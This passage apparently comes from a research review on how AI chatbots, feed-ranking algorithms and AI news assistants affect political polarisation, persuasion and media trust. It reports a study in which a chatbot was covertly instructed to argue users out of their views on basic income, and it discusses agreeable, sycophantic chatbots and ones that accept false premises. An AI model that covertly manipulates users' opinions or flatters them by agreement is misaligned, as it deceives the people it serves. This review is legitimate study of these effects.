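Kim and colleagues' experiment does not rule out that agreement does some harm. They compared every other chatbot with one that shared the participant's party and opinion, and no group had a non-political conversation. Some of the reduction in hostility they report could therefore be an increase among people who talked to the agreeable chatbot. Participants were also most satisfied with that chatbot, rating the others 0.3 to 0.8 points lower on a five-point scale. Given a choice, many people would probably pick it, even though it is the least likely to reduce their hostility.

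A chatbot that favours one side does not necessarily increase polarisation. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* describes experiments by Lin and colleagues in which chatbots argued for a political candidate. In the United States, conversations of about six minutes moved support by nearly four points out of 100. The chatbots were particularly good at reducing opposition, for instance by persuading Trump supporters to view Kamala Harris more favourably.

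Suppose Harris's supporters rate her at 80 and Trump's supporters rate her at 20. If a pro-Harris chatbot adds one point among her supporters and four among his, the gap shrinks from 60 to 57. The biased chatbot has still brought the two camps closer in their view of her. The result could be different if people chose chatbots that shared their politics, as they can in ordinary life.

### From the experiment to ordinary use

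Most of the chatbots described so far had instructions that an ordinary assistant lacks, such as to argue for the middle answer or to play a Republican. The researchers also chose politics as the topic and paid people to discuss it. Hruschka and Appel's participants had to send six messages before they could continue the survey. Experiments like these show how a chatbot can affect people who take part in a political discussion. The effect of ordinary use also depends on how often people have such discussions and on what the chatbot does when nobody has told it to reduce polarisation.

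Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, gave their chatbots little instruction beyond telling them to act as discussion partners. They randomly assigned 4,088 Americans to one of six widely used LLMs, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Three-quarters discussed policy proposals on a topic such as taxes, energy or voting rules, and the rest talked about travel. The policy conversations lasted ten minutes on average, and about 44 per cent of the participants in them said they had changed their views.

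The researchers compared the results with four earlier deliberative polls on the same proposals. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of citizens reads balanced briefings, discusses them in small groups and questions experts. The chatbots tended to move average opinion in the same direction as the polls had. But the gap between Democrats and Republicans narrowed by 0.31 points on an 11-point scale in the polls, while it widened by 0.03 points after the chatbot conversations, a change well within what chance would produce.

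Opinions also became slightly more spread out after the chatbot conversations: the standard deviation rose by about 0.1 points. Spread is a different measure of polarisation from the gap between the parties, and the increase was not clearly larger than in the group that talked about travel. There is therefore little evidence that the chatbots polarised people, but they did not bring the parties together as the polls had.

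Hewitt and colleagues suggest sycophancy as one explanation but did not test it. People in a deliberative poll also meet real opponents and read material that experts have balanced, and either could explain the difference. The choice of topics may also matter. Just over half of the 65 proposals were about how chatbots should behave, and the parties may have disagreed little on these. The researchers also left out immigration because the facts had changed since the polls.

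### Persuasion with and without an audience

Chatbots can be highly persuasive when people agree to listen. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. AI systems changed minds more than professional canvassers, champion debaters and the winners of an online persuasion contest did, even when the human experts chose their issues, prepared in advance and could earn £1,000 bonuses. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) puts the AI systems' advantage over the canvassers and debaters at about 5 points.

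The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can supply and how quickly. After coaching, the human experts could match an AI limited to human writing speed and length. AI was also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven LLMs on 19,145 people and found the models more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

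Persuasion polarises people only if it works better on the side that already agreed. It also requires a conversation about the subject, and in daily life that may seldom happen. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built their own chatbot service, with web search and a phone app, and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. After four weeks, in which people got used to the service, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 of them to one of three groups for the next eight weeks:

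- One group had a chatbot that covertly argued against each user's view of a universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation.
- Another had the same chatbot without the covert instructions.
- A third also had the ordinary chatbot, but at the end had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view of a basic income.

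Eight weeks of covert argument by the chatbot moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations in the intended direction, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. The researchers calculated that in a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, the covert chatbot would have shifted the vote by about 1 percentage point, which could be due to chance, and the open conversation by 21 points.

The covert chatbot had few opportunities to argue for or against a basic income. After five weeks, only a third of its users had taken part in a conversation that mentioned one. The researchers then added suggested topics and an economic news story to everyone's screen, and the share reached 60 per cent by the end of the study. The chatbot arguing for a basic income had more opportunities than the one arguing against it, but its users still averaged only three such conversations in eight weeks.

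The difference is only partly explained by some people never encountering the subject with the covert chatbot. If the chatbot affected only the 60 per cent who did, its effect on them was about 0.06 SD, a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. A passing remark is probably much weaker than a sustained argument. The open conversation's effect was also measured immediately afterwards, when it is likely to be strongest, whereas some of the covert remarks were weeks old when their effect was measured.

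Other writers have also questioned how far laboratory results apply outside the laboratory. Tadepalli argues that there is no evidence yet of such persuasion outside studies, and Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues that turning persuasive ability into real influence may be hard. However, the covert experiment cannot rule out larger effects elsewhere, because its users were paid to have at least ten conversations a week and it covered one policy that gets little political attention.

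Velez and colleagues also did not test whether chatbots polarise their users. The covert chatbot slipped politics into conversations about other subjects and argued against each person's own view, so if it had been more persuasive, supporters and opponents of a basic income would have moved closer together. An agreeable chatbot could confirm a political opinion only when a user expressed one. On the researchers' service, people brought up abortion, immigration and the war in Iran less often than jobs and the economy.

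## Ranked feeds: earlier reviews and field experiments

Social media feeds can show political posts to people who never asked for them, whereas a chatbot discusses politics only when the subject comes up. The algorithms that rank these feeds are AI, but mostly not generative AI. In field experiments that changed the ranking, people's feelings about political opponents changed slightly or not measurably. On X, however, switching the algorithm on changed some opinions about policy and current events.

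### How a feed orders posts

A typical system that ranks posts by predicted engagement estimates how likely the user is to like, reply to or share each post. It multiplies each probability by a weight the company has chosen and adds the results to get a score. On many platforms, the ranked posts include some from accounts the user doesn't follow.

In the invented example below, the company gives a like a weight of 1, a reply 10 and a share 5.

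| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Chance of a share | Score | Score if all weights were 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's holiday photo | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| A news report on the budget | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| An insult aimed at the other party | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.71 | 0.14 |

The insult ranks first because it is the most likely to get a reply, and replies carry a large weight. With equal weights, the holiday photo would rank first. The software does not need to detect that the insult is political or rude. An angry objection also counts as a reply, so people can be shown more of something they dislike.

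A feed may become one-sided in a similar way. If a user mostly likes posts from their own political side, the software predicts that they will like more such posts and ranks them higher, which gives the user more chances to like them.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which sensational, moralising and toxic posts, and posts hostile to the other side, got more engagement. But in an experiment on X, described below, hostile political posts got no more engagement than moderate political ones, although political posts overall got more than other posts. Ranking by engagement might therefore increase the amount of politics in a feed without favouring the most hostile posts.

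### Earlier reviews of digital and social media

The broadest earlier review, with a search last updated in September 2021, covers 496 articles on digital media and democracy. Most of the articles on polarisation linked greater use of digital media to more polarisation, and most of those on trust linked greater use to less trust. The articles on trust more often concerned trust in governments and politics than trust in the media.

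Most of this evidence is correlational. People who are already hostile to their opponents may spend more time on political social media, which would produce the same link. The reviewers found only 24 articles with causal evidence, from experiments or from statistical methods designed to rule out other explanations. These mostly found that internet and social media use increased polarisation in established democracies, with some exceptions. In one field experiment, seeing opposing views on Twitter increased polarisation, while in another, seeing news from opposing outlets on Facebook reduced affective polarisation. In a third, researchers changed Americans' browser settings to favour partisan news sites. This did not substantially shift their political opinions, but it caused a long-term loss of trust in mainstream media.

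*The role of (social) media in political polarization* reviews 94 articles covering 121 studies. Of the articles, 14 are on media content, 55 on what people are exposed to and 25 on media effects. Most studies of social media use linked it to greater polarisation, but two found no effect, and one found that Facebook reduced polarisation by exposing people to more varied information. Every article on people who chose like-minded media reported an increase in issue or affective polarisation. However, some of the research on exposure suggests that influence runs in both directions, with polarised people also seeking out partisan media.

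Neither review covers ranking in much detail. Social media use includes spending time on a platform, meeting strangers and reading their posts, as well as having software choose the order of posts. In the smaller review, only a minority of the articles on exposure dealt with choices made for the viewer. The main result it reports from these articles is that wider access to traditional media can reduce issue polarisation.

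### Echo chambers depend on the method

In an echo chamber, people's opinions are reinforced because they keep meeting others who share them. A filter bubble is a similar setting created by personalised ranking. *A Systematic Review of Echo Chamber Research* (Hartmann, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 129 quantitative studies published up to the end of 2023 to find out why researchers disagree about whether echo chambers exist.

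Much of the disagreement about echo chambers comes from differences in method. Researchers who use computers to analyse social media data, especially whether similar people tend to connect with each other, often find echo chambers. Those who look at the content people see, or survey people about all the media they use, tend not to. An earlier review of 55 studies, which Hartmann and colleagues discuss, found a similar split between studies based on records of online behaviour and those based on people's own accounts.

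Both kinds of result can be correct. A man who reposts only his own party's politicians on Twitter will appear in a tight cluster of like-minded accounts. If he also watches the public broadcaster's news every evening, a survey of his media use will show a varied diet. Surveys have a weakness too, since people may misremember what they saw.

*Trap of Social Media Algorithms* (2025), a review of 30 studies relevant to young people, concludes more firmly that algorithms reinforce ideological sameness. But half of those studies were computational audits or simulations, which don't measure whether real users' opinions change. An audit shows what a platform recommends, and a simulation shows what follows from its programmer's assumptions. To measure changes in opinion, researchers need to alter people's feeds and question them afterwards.

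### The 2020 experiments on Facebook and Instagram

During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta changed the Facebook and Instagram feeds of users who had agreed to take part. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, randomly assigned some of these users to a chronological feed, with the newest posts first, while others kept the usual algorithm.

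People with a chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, reports that on Facebook the share of content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds, while uncivil content fell by almost half. The share from like-minded sources fell from 53.7 to 48.1 per cent, and the share from sources on the other side fell from 20.7 to 18.7 per cent. Yet after three months, Guess and colleagues found no significant change in issue polarisation, affective polarisation or political knowledge.

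Two related experiments on Facebook had similar results. In one, researchers removed all reshared posts from people's feeds. This reduced the amount of political news people saw but had no detectable effect on polarisation or on trust in traditional or social media. It is one of the few feed experiments with evidence on media trust.

In the other experiment, researchers cut exposure to like-minded friends, groups and pages by about a third from late September to late December. None of the eight preregistered attitudes, including affective polarisation, changed measurably. Most of the replacement content came from sources that were neither like-minded nor opposed, so exposure to opposing sources rose by less than exposure to like-minded sources fell.

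These results are strong evidence that a few months of a different feed would not have noticeably calmed American voters in 2020. They are weaker evidence of what the algorithm had done in earlier years. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager who leaked internal documents, has suggested chronological feeds as an improvement, according to Tech Policy Press' *What Can We Learn from the First Studies*. In Stars and Stripes (2023), she objected to the timing of the experiment. She argued that by autumn 2020 thousands of users had already joined very large groups that would fill a chronological feed with problematic posts, and that Meta had introduced emergency measures against the most extreme content.

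Iyer reports that Michael Wagner, the outside academic who evaluated the collaboration between Meta and the researchers, called the studies rigorous but said that Meta had set the agenda in ways that affected the researchers' independence.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Guess and colleagues tested only the effect of leaving an algorithmic feed. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) also tested the effect of starting to use one. In summer 2023, X let users choose between a chronological "Following" feed and an algorithmic "For you" feed. The researchers, who worked independently of X, recruited active American users and randomly assigned them to one feed or the other for about seven weeks; 4,965 people completed the study.

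Before the study began, 76 per cent of participants used the algorithmic feed and 24 per cent the chronological one. Random assignment therefore produced two experiments. One compared about 1,200 people who had used the chronological feed, some of whom stayed with it while others switched the algorithm on. The other compared about 3,760 people who had used the algorithmic feed, some of whom stayed with it while others switched it off.

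Switching the algorithm on moved opinions in a conservative direction. Compared with people who stayed on the chronological feed, those who switched were:

- 4.7 percentage points more likely to give priority to issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration, inflation and crime
- 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable
- 7.4 points less likely to view the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively.

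An index of all the questions on policy and current events moved by 0.12 standard deviations. Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on any of these opinions. Affective polarisation and party loyalty did not change measurably in either direction.

The algorithm may still have increased issue polarisation. Republicans and independents accounted for most of the shift, while Democrats' views hardly moved, which would widen the gap between the parties. But the sample was too small to compare the groups reliably, and the researchers combined Republicans with independents, so a larger study would need to test this.

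#### Why switching off did not reverse the effect

Gauthier and colleagues think that the accounts people follow explain the difference. The algorithm shows users posts from accounts they don't follow, and some users then follow those accounts. For example, a user who follows political activists she discovered in the "For you" feed will still see their posts if she returns to the chronological feed.

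The researchers collected lists of the accounts that 2,387 participants followed. People who switched the algorithm on became more likely to follow conservative activists, by about 0.18 SD, but no more likely to follow liberal accounts. At the end of the study, the share of posts from conservative accounts in these people's chronological feeds would have been 9 percentage points higher than in the feeds of people who had never switched. Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on the kinds of accounts people followed.

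Random assignment shows that the algorithm changed both people's opinions and which accounts they followed, but it doesn't prove that following new accounts changed their opinions. People who had chosen the chronological feed may respond differently from those who had kept the default. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted their data so that the two groups had similar ages, education and other characteristics, and the results held. They could not rule out differences in personality, such as a stronger wish for control in one group.

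#### Fewer posts from news outlets

Some participants installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each feed. News organisations supplied about 27 per cent of posts in the chronological feed but only 11 per cent in the algorithmic one. Political activists supplied about 22 per cent of posts in the chronological feed and 27 per cent in the algorithmic one. Liberal and conservative news outlets each had less than half the share in the algorithmic feed that they had in the chronological one.

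Switching on the ranked feed did not make people follow fewer news outlets, and the study did not measure trust in the media. Readers who see less of an outlet are less likely to notice either its mistakes or its good reporting, so their trust in it could rise or fall.

The shift towards more conservative positions may be specific to X at the time, and it need not mean that anyone designed the algorithm to favour conservatives. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the data scientist Walter Quattrociocchi argues that the algorithm promotes whatever gets engagement, which in this case was more often conservative content. He says the same approach could favour other political views elsewhere.

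### Moving hostile posts up or down

Replacing an algorithmic feed with a chronological one changes many things at once. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, changed only the position of one kind of post. Their browser extension intercepted each participant's X feed, sent it to a server where an LLM scored the posts, and displayed the feed in a new order. Generative AI can therefore help curate a feed without writing any of the posts.

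*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, a 2024 version of the paper, describes the method. The LLM checked every political post for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. Posts with at least four of these features counted as hostile and made up about a tenth of what participants normally saw.

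In July and August 2024, 1,256 Democrats and Republicans took part for ten days. Their feeds were unaltered for the first three days. Over the next seven, the extension pushed hostile posts far down some people's feeds. For others, it added hostile posts that agreed with their politics, taken from other participants' feeds. Each group had its own comparison group with an unaltered feed.

| Change to the feed | Hostile posts seen | Warmth towards the other party the day after the experiment | 95 per cent confidence interval |
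|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile posts moved down | −91 per cent | +2.1 points out of 100 | 0.2 to 4.1 |
| Hostile posts added at random positions | +23 per cent | −2.5 points | −4.8 to −0.2 |

People who saw fewer hostile posts felt slightly warmer towards the other party, and people who saw more felt slightly cooler. In short surveys shown in the feed, the first group also reported less anger and sadness and the second group reported more, but these differences did not appear in the final survey. About three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, which makes it less likely that they were giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

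The two changes had opposite effects, which makes the result more convincing because chance would not often produce that pattern. However, both confidence intervals nearly reach zero. The researchers asked only about feelings towards the other party. If people's feelings towards their own party changed too, the usual measure of affective polarisation could have moved by more or less than 2 points. It is also not known how long the change lasted.

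Jia, Lam and colleagues (2023) had earlier used an LLM to rank political posts in this way in *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions*. This reduced hostility without making people less satisfied with the feed, but the researchers used a fixed feed that they supplied. Piccardi and colleagues reordered people's own feeds on X and found no significant effect on how often they visited the site or how long they stayed.

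### Five alternative rankings over six months

Stray and colleagues used a similar extension for longer and on more platforms. From September 2024 to February 2025, it altered the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of people using desktop computers. Each of the 9,386 participants kept the ordinary feeds or received one of five alternatives:

- Posts and comments with qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning moved up.
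- The same posts moved up, while insults, moral outrage and similar material moved down.
- Posts that challenged stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans replaced other political content.
- Posts that an LLM judged valuable to both parties replaced other political content.
- Posts from 95 credible news sources with varied politics appeared among the rest, making up as much as 15 per cent of the feed.

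Taken together, the alternatives reduced an index of affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. On the feeling thermometer, the gap between people's ratings of the two parties shrank by about 1.5 points. People became warmer towards the other party and cooler towards their own.

Only two alternatives had a statistically significant effect individually. Moving constructive posts up and toxic ones down reduced polarisation by 0.042 SD, and adding news reduced it by 0.044 SD. The estimates for the other three were in the same direction, but chance could explain them. Adding news did not measurably improve people's knowledge of the news, so learning more facts is unlikely to explain why their feelings changed.

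With the alternative feeds, daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit but rose by 0.32 minutes on X. People reported slightly worse experiences on social media, particularly with the added news and the posts that challenged stereotypes. A company might therefore be able to reduce hostility a little without losing much of its audience, but some users would like the feed less.

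The main result is less certain than the number of participants suggests. The surveys received 16,823 responses at sign-up (including some from people outside the final sample), 5,700 just before the election and 3,739 at the end, though Stray and colleagues found no sign that dropouts differed between the groups. Polarisation was also one of ten main outcomes they tested, and only three changed significantly. They detected no effect on empathy for the other side or support for political violence.

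### Why these results can all be right

The experiments tested different changes and often different outcomes, so a null result in one does not cancel an effect in another.

| Change to the feed | Platform and length | Political opinions | Feelings about the parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm replaced by time order (Guess and colleagues) | Facebook and Instagram, three months | No significant change | No significant change |
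| Algorithm switched on (Gauthier and colleagues) | X, seven weeks | More conservative on some issues | No significant change |
| Algorithm switched off (Gauthier and colleagues) | X, seven weeks | No significant change | No significant change |
| Hostile posts moved down (Piccardi and colleagues) | X, seven days | Not the main outcome | Warmer towards the other party |
| Five alternative rankings combined (Stray and colleagues) | Facebook, Reddit and X, up to six months | Not the main outcome | Slightly smaller gap between ratings |

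Like Guess and colleagues, Gauthier and colleagues found no effect on attitudes when they switched the algorithm off, but they did find one when they switched it on. If people keep following the accounts that an algorithm introduced them to, a test that only removes the algorithm will underestimate its past influence. Nobody has tested switching the algorithm on for Facebook users in 2020, so this explanation of the earlier null result is plausible but unproven.

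A chronological feed may also have offsetting effects. On Facebook, it nearly halved uncivil content but increased content from untrustworthy sources. If the drop in uncivil content made people less hostile and the rise in untrustworthy content made them more hostile, average hostility might not change. Piccardi and colleagues avoided this problem by changing only where hostile posts appeared in the feed.

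The amount of politics in the feed matters too. Links to political news made up about 4 per cent of what American adults saw on Facebook around the 2020 election. About a third of the posts Piccardi's participants saw on X concerned politics or social issues, partly because the researchers excluded people with very little such content. The definitions of politics differ, but a new ranking clearly had more political content to change on X.

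Some of the disagreement is only about whether a small effect counts as an effect. In *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?*, Cunningham calculates that the Meta experiments ruled out effects of 0.03 SD or more on affective polarisation from changing the feed. Stray and colleagues report a reduction of 0.027 SD, just below that limit, so an effect of that size could have gone undetected in 2020.

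### From one person's feed to the whole country

Small effects on individuals might add up if a platform changed everyone's feed. In all these experiments, participants' friends mostly kept their usual feeds and went on sharing the same kinds of posts. Politicians and journalists also had no reason to write differently for a few thousand volunteers. Stray and colleagues expect a platform-wide change to reduce polarisation more than their experiment did, partly because they could not alter feeds on phones, where most people use social media. Their prediction is reasonable, but their experiment could not test it.

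Cunningham, an economist who used to work at Facebook and Twitter, makes a similar argument about the harm social media may already have done. He estimates that the total effect of social media could be 10 or 20 times what the Meta experiments could measure, because those experiments changed only part of one person's feed for a short time. Multiplying their upper limit of 0.03 SD by 10 or 20 gives 0.3 to 0.6 SD. Affective polarisation in the United States has grown by about 1.1 SD in 40 years, so this would be between a quarter and just over half of the increase.

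That is a rough upper limit, and Cunningham doubts that social media caused most of the rise. American polarisation had been growing for 20 years before social media, and much of the growth since 2014 was among people without internet access. Cable television and talk radio also spread partisan argument, and polarisation has not risen similarly in other countries with the same platforms.

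## Tests of AI assistants that answer and summarise news

A ranked feed selects which articles people see, while an AI assistant also rewrites them. Researchers found frequent errors when they audited assistants that had to find their own sources. AI browsers were mostly accurate when summarising an article already on the screen, and their summaries were less slanted and less angry in tone than the originals. There is much less evidence on how AI answers and summaries affect readers.

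### The EBU and BBC audit

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran one of the largest audits with the BBC. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 common questions, such as "Is Türkiye in the EU?", to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. Each prompt asked the assistant to use the broadcaster's own reports where possible. Journalists then rated 2,709 answers. According to DW, a German broadcaster that took part, the journalists did not know which assistant had written each answer.

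The journalists looked for five kinds of problem, and called each one they found either "some issues" or "significant issues":

- Accuracy: the answer gets facts wrong, or its quotations do not match the source.
- Sourcing: the cited source does not support the claim, or there is no source.
- Opinion and fact: the answer does not make clear which is which.
- Editorialisation: the answer adds a point of view that is not in the cited source.
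- Context: a reader who is not an expert would come away with an incomplete or misleading picture.

In the study, 45 per cent of answers had at least one significant issue. Sourcing problems were the most common (31 per cent), followed by problems with accuracy (20 per cent) and context (14 per cent). Gemini had significant issues in 76 per cent of its answers, mostly with sourcing. Without Gemini, the overall figure would be about 34 per cent. The four assistants had similar rates of accuracy problems, from 18 to 22 per cent.

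Some of the errors were basic. In late May 2025, a month after Pope Francis died, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini all named him as the current pope. Copilot's answer also included the date of his death. When asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Gemini quoted a satirical Radio France segment as if it were reporting. The journalist who reviewed that answer complained that it spread false information in Radio France's name.

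The choice of questions affects these rates. Excluding problems with sourcing, journalists found significant issues in 48 per cent of answers about whether Trump was starting a trade war, but in only 9 per cent of those about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The broadcasters also have an interest in the result, since the report recommends that regulators act and that publishers have more control over their content. Hiding the assistants' names kept the comparison between them fair, but journalists could still be strict about how AI had used their employers' work.

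The BBC ran a similar test of its own in December 2024. Nieman Lab reports that 51 per cent of the answers had significant issues and that 13 per cent of the quotations attributed to BBC articles were altered or did not appear in the article. In the BBC's part of the 2025 audit, 37 per cent of answers had significant issues. The improvement may be larger, because the BBC used paid versions of most of the assistants in the first test and free versions in the second.

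All of these models are now old. In July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still gave the 2025 error rates, alongside a newer survey in which 10 per cent of people used chatbots for news.

### Questions about the day's news

Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, tested newer chatbots on narrower questions. Every day for two weeks in February 2026, an LLM wrote 150 multiple-choice questions about details, such as a figure or a place, in that day's articles from six BBC services in different languages. Six chatbots with web search answered all 2,100 questions.

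On average, the chatbots answered 88 per cent of the questions correctly. Gemini 3 Flash did best, at 95.6 per cent, though it had written the questions, which may have helped it slightly. GPT-5 scored 85 per cent and the older GPT-4o mini 69 per cent.

Without the five answer options, which real users do not get, accuracy on one day's questions fell from 87 to about 71 per cent. The test was stricter than it sounds, because an answer counted as correct only if it matched the BBC article. For example, a BBC Hindi article said Indians made up 7 per cent of the world's merchant sailors, while English-language shipping reports said 10 to 12 per cent. A chatbot that repeated the English figure was marked wrong, even though it had reported its source accurately.

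More than 70 per cent of the errors arose in this way or because the chatbot found nothing relevant. Once a chatbot had the right source, it usually gave the right answer. Accuracy was 79 per cent in Hindi and 89 to 91 per cent in the other languages. When answering Hindi questions, the chatbots cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. The researchers sent all their questions from servers in the United States, which may have made this worse.

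The chatbots did far worse when the question contained a mistake. In one question, the researchers wrongly attributed another organisation's figure to the Heritage Foundation. On 100 such questions in English, the four chatbots' accuracy ranged from 70 per cent for Grok 4 to 19 per cent for GPT-5, which accepted the false premise 64 per cent of the time. This could matter for polarisation, because if supporters of each party bring their own misconceptions to a chatbot and it builds on them, the two sides will get different accounts of the same event. Suzgun and colleagues did not test this.

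### Summaries of an article on the screen

Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, studied a simpler task, in which a browser summarises the page a user is reading. They had Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity's Comet each summarise 13,777 political articles from 15 American outlets, five each from the left, centre and right. An LLM then compared every sentence of the 41,331 summaries with the original article.

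In the average summary, the article supported 82.8 per cent of the sentences and contradicted 2.5 per cent. The remaining 14.7 per cent contained something that was not in the article, often true background information. Edge did best, with 88 per cent of sentences supported, and Chrome worst, with 77 per cent. The browsers were about equally accurate for left-wing, centrist and right-wing outlets. People who checked 880 of the sentences agreed with the LLM on 94 per cent of them.

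### Why the audits seem to disagree

Xia and colleagues say their results support a less pessimistic view than earlier audits such as the EBU's. But much of the difference arises because the teams gave the AI different tasks and counted errors differently.

| | EBU | Suzgun and colleagues | Xia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems | Four free assistants, May and June 2025 | Six chatbots, February 2026 | Three browsers, February and March 2026 |
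| Task | Find sources and answer a common question | Find a detail in the day's news | Summarise one article |
| Standard | Journalists' judgement | The BBC article behind the question | The article itself |
| Unit scored | Whole answer | One multiple-choice answer | One sentence |
| Main result | 45 per cent with a significant issue | 88 per cent correct | 83 per cent supported |

The most important difference is that the browsers did not have to search. Suzgun's chatbots made most of their errors in finding the right source, a step that a browser skips when it summarises an open page. The browser also has little opportunity to cite the wrong source, which was the problem the EBU reported most often.

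Whether a study counts errors per sentence or per answer matters nearly as much. The summaries that Xia and colleagues checked by hand had about ten sentences each. If every sentence had an independent 2.5 per cent chance of contradicting the article, about 22 per cent of summaries would contain at least one contradiction. That is close to the EBU's finding that 20 per cent of answers had significant accuracy problems. The true share would be lower if contradictions cluster in a few summaries, and many were trivial, such as a plural in place of a singular. Even so, a system with 83 per cent of its sentences supported could be similar in quality to one with significant accuracy problems in 20 per cent of its answers.

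The tests also use different standards. Xia and colleagues score a browser's output against the article, so a browser that repeats a newspaper's mistake gets full marks, whereas a journalist might catch the mistake. A true sentence of background counts against the browser if the article does not mention it. The systems tested in 2026 were also newer, and nobody has put the same models through both kinds of test, so it is unclear how much of the difference in results is real improvement.

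### Accurate summaries and balanced ones

Xia and colleagues also had an LLM rate the slant of every article and summary on a five-point scale from far left to far right. The summaries were less slanted than the original for 28 per cent of left-leaning articles and 33 per cent of right-leaning ones, and 95 per cent of neutral articles got neutral summaries. The browsers reduced anger more often, toning it down in 56 per cent of angry articles and adding it to only 2 per cent of the others. They were less consistent about fear, reducing it in 21 per cent of the articles that expressed it and adding it to 12 per cent of those that did not.

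Some of this reduction could be scoring error, since the LLM's ratings of slant matched people's only 80 per cent of the time. An article wrongly rated as slanted will often seem to become neutral when the LLM rates its summary, but such errors should make neutral articles seem to become slanted about as often. The average browser wrote less slanted summaries of roughly 1,650 slanted articles and slanted summaries of about 440 neutral ones, so most of the reduction is probably real.

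The browsers treated the parties differently. They softened 41 per cent of articles favourable to Republicans and 23 per cent of those critical of Republicans. For Democrats, the figures were 35 and 33 per cent. Edge was the most uneven, reducing slant in 53 per cent of right-leaning articles and 34 per cent of left-leaning ones. After reading examples, the researchers suggest that this may reflect how journalists express support and criticism, rather than a bias in the browsers.

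A summary with a neutral tone can also be unbalanced. It could leave out one side's best argument and still score 100 per cent for accuracy, because the researchers checked only the sentences it contained. It could also make a well-founded accusation sound like a difference of opinion. Xia and colleagues point out that they measured the text and not its readers, so they cannot say whether calmer summaries make anyone less hostile or more trusting.

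### Rewriting headlines for the other side

In *Can AI Debias the News?*, Feroz and Kunst (2026) used ten opinion headlines and their subheadings from MSNBC, a left-leaning American broadcaster. They chose the ones that conservatives had found least trustworthy in a pretest. OpenAI's o3-mini rewrote them, and participants saw either the original or the rewritten version of each, chosen at random.

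In the first experiment, the LLM only replaced strong words with milder ones, such as "attack" with "criticism". This did not measurably change how trustworthy or complete 176 conservatives found the headlines, or how open they were to the writer's view.

In the second experiment, the LLM could rephrase whole sentences in a style meant to suit conservatives. For example, it changed a headline's description of a Trump policy from "a license to discriminate" to "viewed as permitting discrimination". Conservatives rated the rewritten headlines 0.37 points more trustworthy on a seven-point scale, and liberals rated them 0.16 points more trustworthy. The increase was largest among people with little trust in the media.

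Conservatives accepted the LLM's version more readily, but it may have been less accurate. When other conservatives compared the two versions side by side, they said in 38 per cent of cases that a factual claim had changed, even though the researchers had told the LLM to preserve the facts. Changing an accusation into a report that some people make it arguably changes the substance. The experiment did not measure trust in MSNBC or feelings towards liberals.

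Feroz and Kunst repeated both experiments with simulated participants. They gave LLMs the age, gender, race and attitudes of each real participant and asked them to answer as that person would. With o3-mini, simulated conservatives rated the headlines with milder words 0.27 points more trustworthy, although real conservatives had barely reacted. For the rephrased headlines, the simulated increase was 0.54 points, about 50% larger than the real one. Three of the six models they tried also wrongly predicted that liberals would react badly.

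### Credibility scores and summaries in discussions

AI can also rate news without rewriting it. Hoq, Facciani and Weninger (2025), in *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception*, asked 1,000 people to rate the accuracy of 21 political headlines. Some saw ChatGPT's rating of each headline, from "accurate" to "inaccurate". Others saw labels from Ground News, a service that classifies the political leaning of news coverage, or the same labels reversed. A comparison group saw no labels.

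Despite the paper's title, the Ground News labels raised average accuracy ratings slightly more than ChatGPT's verdicts did. ChatGPT's verdicts had a larger effect on willingness to share, and their effect on accuracy ratings varied less across the political spectrum. The Ground News labels were less persuasive to conservatives. Verdicts that both sides accept could help them agree on more facts, but the experiment did not measure how the two sides felt about each other.

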